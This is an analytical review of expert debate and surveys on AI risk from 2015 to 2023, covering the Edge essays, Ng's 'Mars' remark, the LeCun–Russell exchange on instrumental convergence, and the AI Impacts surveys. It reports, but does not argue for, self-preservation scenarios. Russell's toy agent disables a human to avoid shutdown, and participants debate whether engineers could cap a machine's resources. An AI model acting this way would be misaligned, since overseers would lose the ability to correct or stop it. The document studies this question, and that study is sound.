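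*TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks* (Faggella, 2016) reports that for the next century, more experts chose mismanagement (27%) than automation and the economy (21%), reversing the order for the shorter period. Faggella calls the 36% who chose automation for the shorter period "the majority", but they were only 12 people. The rise in mismanagement from 15% to 27% is a difference of four people.

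Emerj's staff acknowledge that they made the categories after reading the answers, and some answers would fit more than one. Danko Nikolic wrote that he did not see "any of these dangers", but then added that AI might widen the gap between rich and poor. András Kornai named financial algorithms, which he described as superintelligences that already lacked human-centred goals. His answer could count as an economic risk, but it is also Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective. "Mismanagement" could cover anything from a careless employer to the loss of control over a superintelligence. Outsiders can't re-sort the answers, because Emerj limited access to its paying research members in 2018.

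Subjective judgement has also been a difficulty for researchers with far more data. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a recent survey with thousands of written answers, in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. The team acknowledged that subjective judgement had shaped its categories.

### The Edge essays

In January 2015, the website Edge asked nearly 200 public intellectuals, "What do you think about machines that think?" The prompt mentioned Bostrom and quoted Hawking on the end of the human race, which steered writers towards superintelligence. Bensinger excerpted 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers in *What to think about machines that think* (2015). He was writing for MIRI and favoured passages about machines' motives and their consequences. Four of the writers were MIRI advisers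 or staff.

Even so, the excerpts cover many kinds of risk. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, worried about privacy, because a program could work out someone's sexual orientation from a few Facebook "likes". Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, thought the danger depended on how much leeway people gave a machine. One told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would mostly destroy jobs, while one told to survive, reproduce and improve might mean humans had very little time left.

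In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who later helped prove that fairness conditions conflict, imagined a program that approves loans. A rejected applicant asks what to change before applying again, and an executive asks whether a program that works in Britain will also work in Brazil. Nobody can answer either of them well, because nobody understands how the program decides. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allowed that people might eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but thought people should first worry about letting machines make decisions that the machines were not intelligent enough to make.

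### "Overpopulation on the planet Mars"

The most common argument against worrying about existential risk was that the danger was too far off. Andrew Ng gave the best-known version in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might have to deal with it in hundreds or thousands of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

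He also had a technical reason. Translation programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. This example soon became outdated. In an interview for Martin Ford's 2018 book, Yoshua Bengio recalled breakthroughs in machine translation in 2014 and 2015 that Google was using by 2016.

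Russell had already answered this sort of argument on Edge with the example of Ernest Rutherford, a physicist who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's failure to see a path to something may be poor evidence that it is centuries away. It does not make another such surprise likely, since plenty of technologies arrived late or never. In his own Edge essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a warp drive. But he inadvertently supplied a second example of mistaken experts when he recalled that many researchers had wrongly been sure there was no future in backpropagation, the method behind deep learning.

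Ng's argument about productive work did not last either, because Amodei and colleagues published their five problems in June 2016, and a student could start on any of them. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng used his comparison at a San Francisco conference that March. Ng used it again at Stanford in January 2017, after the five problems had been published. He also kept talking about evil and sentience, though Russell's argument requires neither.

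Researchers who gave dates disagreed widely. Legg had predicted in an interview that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". His forecast now looks much more accurate than Ng's.

In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Bengio used an image from LeCun to say that researchers were nearing the top of one hill and could now see others behind it, but not how many. He refused to guess a date for AGI, except to say that it would not come in the next few years. Ford asked all 23 of his interviewees for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099 (The Verge, 2018). Only two let Ford print their names beside their guesses, and theirs were the most extreme. Ray Kurzweil of Google said 2029 and Brooks said 2200. The other 16 did not want to be held to a date, even in a book about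 the future of AI, which is a reason to be careful with the dates that researchers did give in public.

### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics objected to the concept of superintelligence more than to the timing. Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, wrote for Edge that people treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a reply to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, similarly blamed "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". Norvig's example is a good reason not to expect a machine to solve everything, but a machine would not need to solve everything to become hard to switch off.

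On Edge, Tom Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A machine would have to run experiments on the world, discover simplifying structures that make hard problems tractable, design new computing mechanisms, and give those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Only the last step worried him, and he thought engineers could prevent it by limiting resources, as they routinely do when testing new devices. He dismissed the idea that a devious machine might persuade people to give it more resources.

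That depends on everyone keeping to the limits. Joscha Bach, another Edge contributor, expected every large company and government to feel forced to build and use generally intelligent machines, because those that did not would be "threatened with extinction". If Bach was right, competition might push Dietterich's engineers to relax the limits even without any persuasion from the machine.

### The debate about self-preservation

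LeCun's main argument, which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), was that machines would not want to take over. They argued that humans associate intelligence with dominance because their primate ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. But orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun and Zador thought that war, lost jobs and failures in life-critical systems deserved more concern.

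When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, several researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange. "Instrumental convergence" refers to the step in Russell's argument that leads from almost any goal to self-preservation.

Russell replied with a toy problem. An agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would stop the agent with probability *p*, leaving the human alone yields 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button yields 1. So the agent presses the button however small *p* is, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival or dominance.

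Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation stops the agent with probability *r*, pressing the button yields only 1 − *r*, and the agent does better to leave the human alone whenever *r* is greater than *p*. LeCun wanted designers to add safeguards to the objective. In the toy problem, a penalty *h* for harming someone lowers the value of pressing the button to 1 − *h*, with the same effect. Either change can protect the human, but neither supports the claim that a machine without drives has no reason to protect itself. Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent to a more capable machine. As for penalties, Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed out that there are too many possible harms for designers to list.

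LeCun had other reasons for confidence. He argued that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add safeguards later. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power. His first point holds for errands but not for open-ended goals such as making money. His second assumes that the machine would let people change its objective, but a machine pursuing its current objective has the same reason to prevent that as to prevent a shutdown. Bengio, trying to summarise both sides, inferred that Russell worried that the guard machine would be armed and might have a badly chosen objective of its own.

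Francesca Rossi of IBM asked why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values. Russell answered that companies did so all the time. One of his examples was a Google program that minimised its total number of labelling errors and had labelled a black user and his friend as gorillas. He used a standard example of algorithmic bias to support an argument about existential risk.

In one exchange, LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and fix it. The two agreed by then that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but they still disagreed about whether people would always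 manage to do so in time. Bengio worried that as machines and organisations gained power, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun replied to such worries that existing systems were not autonomous, and that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it.

LeCun's position in the thread was more moderate than the press coverage suggested. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opens with his remark that, until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". In the same thread, he wrote that designing good objectives was hard and that there would "no doubt" be mistakes. The participants do not seem to have persuaded one another. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a reviewer on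 the Alignment Forum doubted that people had significantly changed their minds.

Bengio did change his later. In April 2023, after signing a letter that called for a pause in AI development, he wrote that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that his opinion "has changed", as Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, records. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, and has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*

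### Whether the talk harmed the field

Some researchers also thought the warnings were bad for AI research. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He was referring to a cycle in which researchers or reporters promise too much, the machines fall short, and funders withdraw. Stories about superintelligence can feed that cycle even when meant as warnings, because they too exaggerate what current machines can do. Oren Etzioni also objected publicly to the alarm, and in 2016 he polled other AI experts to dispute it.

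Russell answered that control is part of the subject. On his website he compared AI to nuclear fusion, whose researchers see containing the reaction as one of their main problems, not as an attack on their field. In any case, a warning may be true even if it costs the field money. If the objection influenced researchers at all, it gave those with private concerns a reason to keep quiet. Russell said that senior people who had never expressed concern publicly were telling him privately that the issue was serious. Nobody can check that, but it is consistent with the 16 anonymous guesses in Ford's book.

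Ng had a different complaint, that the warnings drew attention away from people who would lose their jobs. At Stanford in January 2017, he said that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He had also called jobs the bigger worry in the Mars interview, though articles about killer robots often cast him as simply an optimist about AI.

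People who believed in the risk sometimes tried to explain why others were sceptical instead of answering their arguments. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Both AI researchers and people whose institutes study existential risk have careers and budgets to protect, but that doesn't show whether Russell's argument is right.

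### Did both sides want the same thing?

In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, responded to articles that quoted a few sceptical researchers as though they spoke for the field. He claimed that the sceptics and those worried about AI risk hardly disagreed about what to do. One of the articles, by Ramez Naam, relied on Michael Littman and three of his peers. Littman called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*).

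In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a review posted on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that sceptics and believers alike wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and nobody to panic. The Future of Life Institute quoted the review soon afterwards. In her summary for the institute, Krakovna found it encouraging that there was "less controversy than one might expect".

Alexander had some good evidence. LeCun had said that an AI uprising, even if very unlikely and distant, called for thought, precautions and guidelines, like those that bioethics panels drew up before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz had compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some investment.

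The claim fits Ng less well, because he had said three months earlier that such work was unproductive. The believers on Alexander's list also held different views, since a prominent researcher could qualify by making several strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", a point at which machines rapidly outstrip people. Hans Moravec expected robots to supersede humans and welcomed them as our heirs. Richard Sutton thought AIs would not be under human control and that "conventional humans will be less important", though he wanted society to prepare. David McAllester feared self-improving machines but expected early AGI to be safe, and useful for testing ways to control later systems.

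Alexander admitted that there were "very serious differences" over how quickly to act. Some researchers thought they could deal with the problem when they came to it, while others feared that events would then move too fast. This is a large exception to their agreement. In 2015 they could easily agree that a few bright people should work on early problems, because that would have taken almost no resources. By 2019 Russell was telling LeCun that "we need to change the way we do AI", and LeCun was replying that the problems Russell described had nothing to do with AI as such and were a matter of law, economics and policy.

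Alexander accused the journalists of cherry-picking, but he deliberately left sceptics off his own list, which people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute helped him compile. The competing lists show that eminent researchers held both views. Finding out how many held each view required asking researchers who were not already known for their opinions.

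## Surveys about advanced AI and its dangers

Survey organisers can estimate how common a view is if they choose people by a fixed rule and enough of those people answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. One question asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey forty years later.

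### Four groups of experts, 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a term not already associated with a particular camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also asked them to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

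| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The combined figures depend heavily on the choice of groups. Two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that one or both of the survey's organisers had run or hosted. Müller and Bostrom summarised the answers as about a one in three chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad. Among the most cited authors, the group that best represents mainstream technical research, the figure was about one in five, based on only 29 people.

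Some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, replied that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". The invitation said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, so people who thought the subject silly knew what the survey was for before deciding whether to answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, far too few to show what the non-respondents thought.

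### One question for the AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute thought that experts in the field would give a different answer. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

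Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, quotes one Fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never" and another who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

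In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked for a date, not about a threat, and had treated a late date as a lack of worry. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni was counting one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore catastrophic climate change if most experts thought it was more than 25 years away.

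They also denied that the two surveys conflicted, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put a 50% chance of human-level machines, let alone superintelligent ones, more than 25 years away. They pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This figure is more relevant to the threat than Etzioni's, but it again rests on 29 people, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe.

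Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics still differed on many details. He did not defend the inference that superintelligent AI is not a threat if it is a long way off.

His poll is still decent evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear it, but the other 54 in his 92.5% could have held almost any view of its danger. They also could not express uncertainty about the date. A Fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2040 would have had to tick "more than 25 years".

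### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

That spring Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran a larger survey with Dafoe and two others, which they described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The organisers paid people to take part and did not mention the subject in the invitation. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

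Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Bostrom's. Unaided machines had to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI exists by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The average probability reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

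An average of this kind can hide strong disagreement. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half were certain that it would not arrive before 2100, the curve would stay at 50% for 65 years, a probability that no respondent had given. The real answers also differed widely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an average date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America.

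The answers also depended on how the questions were worded. When the organisers asked in what year the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked other people for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, although consistent forecasters would have said 50%. The gap was even wider when they asked about "all jobs" instead of "all tasks".

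### An important problem, but not for now

The organisers also asked about Russell's argument. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the passage respondents read from his Edge essay, which covers badly specified objectives, the drive for self-preservation and the story of King Midas. The first question was whether the argument "points at an important problem". Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, and 19% said it was not an important one. The other 70% considered it important: 31% moderately, 34% more than moderately, and 5% among the most important problems in the field.

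Respondents then rated the value of working on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Sixty-three per cent said it was less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable, and 8% said more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them (70 + 63 − 100) must have thought that Russell had identified an important problem but that working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems.

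Scott Alexander, who disclosed that he was in a relationship with Grace, offered two explanations on Slate Star Codex. Researchers may have found the danger plausible but seen little point in working on it yet. Or they may have been like people who agree that the money they spend on luxuries would do more good if given to the poor but keep buying them, because acting on the argument would be a lot of work and make them look odd.

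A third explanation draws on a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming, repeated in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong discussion of the later results. Hamming said that a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack" on it, not because of its consequence. Few researchers could have named such an attack in spring 2016. Amodei and colleagues published their five problems in the last days of the survey, after most people had probably answered.

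The answers to a question about difficulty are some evidence against this. Only 33% thought that Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 26% thought it was easier. People who regard a problem as real, no harder than usual and not worth much effort today probably expect to solve it later, when advanced AI is closer. This is a milder form of the argument from distance than Ng's remark about Mars. Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so this is an inference from their answers to three multiple-choice questions.

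Respondents were more favourable to safety research in general. Grace and colleagues report that 48% wanted society to give it more priority (the rows of their table add up to 47%), and only about one in nine wanted less. But the questionnaire defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Its examples included making programs easier to interpret and studying how to spread AI's benefits, as well as research on existential risk, so a respondent could want more safety research without thinking about extinction.

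### Small chances and misunderstandings

Most respondents expected HLMI to do more good than harm. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At least half the respondents gave that last outcome a 5% chance or more, but this does not mean that the field agreed on 5%.

The organisers also asked how much concerns about AI risk came from misunderstandings of the research, and which misunderstandings were most important. Of the 118 people who responded, 74 described the ones they thought most important. AI Impacts sorted their answers into overlapping categories. The largest, with 13 answers, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven mentioned the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, ten mentioned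 other exaggerated ideas of what current systems can do, and nine said people underestimated how far AI was from handling open-ended tasks. Smaller groups blamed fiction, poor reporting, or the idea that AI will be humanlike or sentient.

Only two people named the opposite mistake, overestimating how far away strong AI was. The question invited respondents to correct the public, so it was likely to draw complaints that people were too alarmed. Still, the answers show that these researchers saw misjudging the distance to strong AI as central to what outsiders got wrong.

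### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, with authors from the same two conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies from about 4,271 people contacted. In October 2023 the group wrote to authors from six leading publication venues and offered each $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the detailed percentages.

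| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Russell's argument points at an important problem | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Work on it now is less valuable than other work | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| The problem is harder than others in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
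| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Opinion about working on Russell's problem changed most before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who considered such work less valuable fell by 23 percentage points, while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year. Over the next year, the date moved by 13 years and the share fell by another 10 points. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same throughout, and the mean fell after ChatGPT. Dafoe and Russell had said in 2016 that when a person expects HLMI and how much they worry about it are separate matters, and the two moved largely independently across these surveys.

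It is less clear why researchers came to value the work more. By 2022 they had lists of problems, workshops and published methods, which fits Hamming's remark. They had also seen GPT-3, and they thought the problem was harder than they had in 2016, perhaps because some people had tried to solve it.

The estimates of disaster are less reliable than their stability suggests. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2% for a similar question asked in late 2019. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some people for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and others for the chance that this would happen through "human inability to control" advanced AI. The medians were 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

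About 150 people answered each version, so the difference between the medians could have been chance. But the medians were the same in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the first version and 661 the second. Respondents apparently thought a disaster was more likely when the question described how it would happen.

### Objections to the questions

The 2023 results produced headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction specified no mechanism.

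Dietterich objected in particular that some questions told people to assume that HLMI would exist. This matters because the overall risk is a product:

P(disaster from HLMI) = P(HLMI exists) × P(disaster, if HLMI exists)

A respondent who gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 20% chance of ever existing, and disaster a 5% chance if it does, believes the overall risk is 1%. If the survey asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, this respondent will answer 5%, and a reader who overlooks that assumption will take the risk to be five times what the respondent believes.

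The direct questions about extinction did not require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and the median answers were 5% and 10%. This answers part of Dietterich's objection. But without that assumption, people who doubt that HLMI will ever exist should have given a lower number, and the median did not fall. Many respondents may have answered 5%, as they would to any question of this kind, to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out."

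Grace (2017) had raised this possibility in *Some survey results!*. She thought a 5% chance of something close to extinction deserved special notice, but that it could "easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

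Grace and colleagues replied that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, and that those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher figures. The evidence for the second point is inconsistent. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for those who had thought more is 5%, and the two figures can hardly both be right. The difference was more modest on the direct extinction question, where the median was 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little.

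It seems safest to read the 5% as "small but not negligible". That reading still distinguishes most respondents from the quarter who, in 2022, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly zero.

The sponsors also drew criticism. The Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's institute at Oxford), the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, all of which were concerned about existential risk, supported the 2016 survey. Later money came from similar funders. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that such work is easy to fund, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. Grace also says that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased.

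The sponsors' interests probably influenced which questions were asked more than they influenced the results. The 2016 survey had no questions about discrimination or privacy. In 2023 the organisers added questions about 11 possible harms, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The organisers also tried a definition of safety research that included work on biased models, but it made no significant difference to how many respondents wanted more safety research.

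### Who answered and who did not

In each survey, about 80% or more of the people contacted did not reply. Grace and colleagues compared 406 people who responded in 2016 with 399 who did not, and described the differences as small. On average, though, the non-respondents had more citations (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive, which limits how much these differences could have biased the forecasts.

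Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to the survey in 2023, suspected that junior people were more likely to answer because they get less email. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. But 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. Among people with 20 years or more in their field, the share was lower but still substantial, at 48%.

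Differences of opinion are harder to check than differences in age. Grace notes that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. If worried activists had made up much of the sample, removing everyone with a strong interest should have lowered the median.

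This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because people with little interest who answered may still differ from people with little interest who deleted the email. The 85% who didn't respond may have been less worried than those who did, which could make the true median lower than the reported one, and there is only indirect evidence against this. At least one prominent sceptic, Dietterich, did not take part because of the questions.

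Mitchell also complained that the organisers had left out FAccT, the fairness conference, and a similar conference on AI ethics. Her point applies even more to the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which went only to researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML. Researchers who had moved their work on discrimination to a separate conference were therefore less likely to receive the questions. The surveys cover mainstream machine learning, and may well overstate how much of the wider research community's worry was about superintelligence.

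### Mathematics as a test of the dates

The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and some of these forecasts can now be compared with events. One task was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals, including coming up with the theorems. The average forecast for this task reached a 50% probability after about 43 years, in 2059, the latest date for any of the 32. Another task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and its average forecast reached 50% after about 34 years, in 2050. When asked for the chance of success within ten years, respondents gave a median answer of 5% for both tasks.

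In October 2023, respondents still thought AI was 22 years away from proving publishable theorems. That forecast had hardly changed from the year before, despite ChatGPT's release. They put AI 27 years away from solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input.

AI reached this level much sooner. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) described the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November, which settled a question in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was also proved with AI that month. It is debatable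 whether machines yet do such work "routinely and autonomously", but systems this strong should have little trouble with the Putnam.

At least one forecast was too early. In 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in late 2023 researchers still considered this a task for the coming years. HLMI had not arrived by December 2026, since machines could not yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. Events given a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and a few surprises are normal among 32 tasks. But these researchers expected mathematics to take the longest of all the tasks, and their central estimate was about three decades too late.

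The results in mathematics weaken the argument from distance more than the average forecasting error would. That argument holds that dangerous machines are far off, and that work on controlling them can therefore wait. Dafoe and Russell had attacked the second claim. The mathematics results undermine the first, because anyone who wants to wait needs to know roughly how long they have. A researcher who decided in 2016 to take up Russell's problem 15 years before machines could do original mathematics would, on the survey's forecast, have planned to begin in 2044.

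Other reasons for doubting the danger did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. LeCun thought that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves, and Dietterich thought that engineers could limit the machines' resources.

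## Surveys that asked about many concerns at once

The 2016 survey left out discrimination and privacy, so its results could not show whether respondents worried more about these or about the dangers it covered. Two surveys before ChatGPT's release covered a wider range of concerns. A team at University College London ran a third in 2024, but they asked the question very differently, so it is useful here mainly as a comparison.

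### Thirteen issues on one scale

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 or had taken part in the 2016 survey. Of those, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Respondents were more likely than a sample of people who did not reply to be doctoral students (33% against 20%) and to work at universities (80% against 68%).

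The main question was "how important is it for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" various issues over the next ten years. Respondents moved a slider between 0 (not at all important) and 3 (very important). Each person saw five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, so each issue received between 147 and 179 ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared the averages with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults:

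| Issue | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safe autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical failures, such as a long regional power cut | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Treaties on autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Accuracy and transparency in medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
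| Cyberattacks that use AI | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Systems that are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| A good standard of living for people who lose jobs to automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Fairness and transparency in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Risks from US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The order of the top five means little, because the averages for first and fifth place differ by only 0.06. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.07.

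The gap between criminal justice and hiring is 0.41, far too large to be chance, although the two items differ only in the setting they name. Researchers evidently did not rate "fairness" as a single concern. Nobody asked them why, but they may have thought a wrong prison sentence worse than a wrong job rejection, or remembered the dispute over COMPAS.

Unemployment also ranked near the bottom, but the item was about a remedy, a guaranteed standard of living. A researcher who expected mass unemployment but disliked that remedy had good reason to give the item a low score. Even so, its average score was closer to "somewhat important" than to "very important", while the top five items were all closer to "very important".

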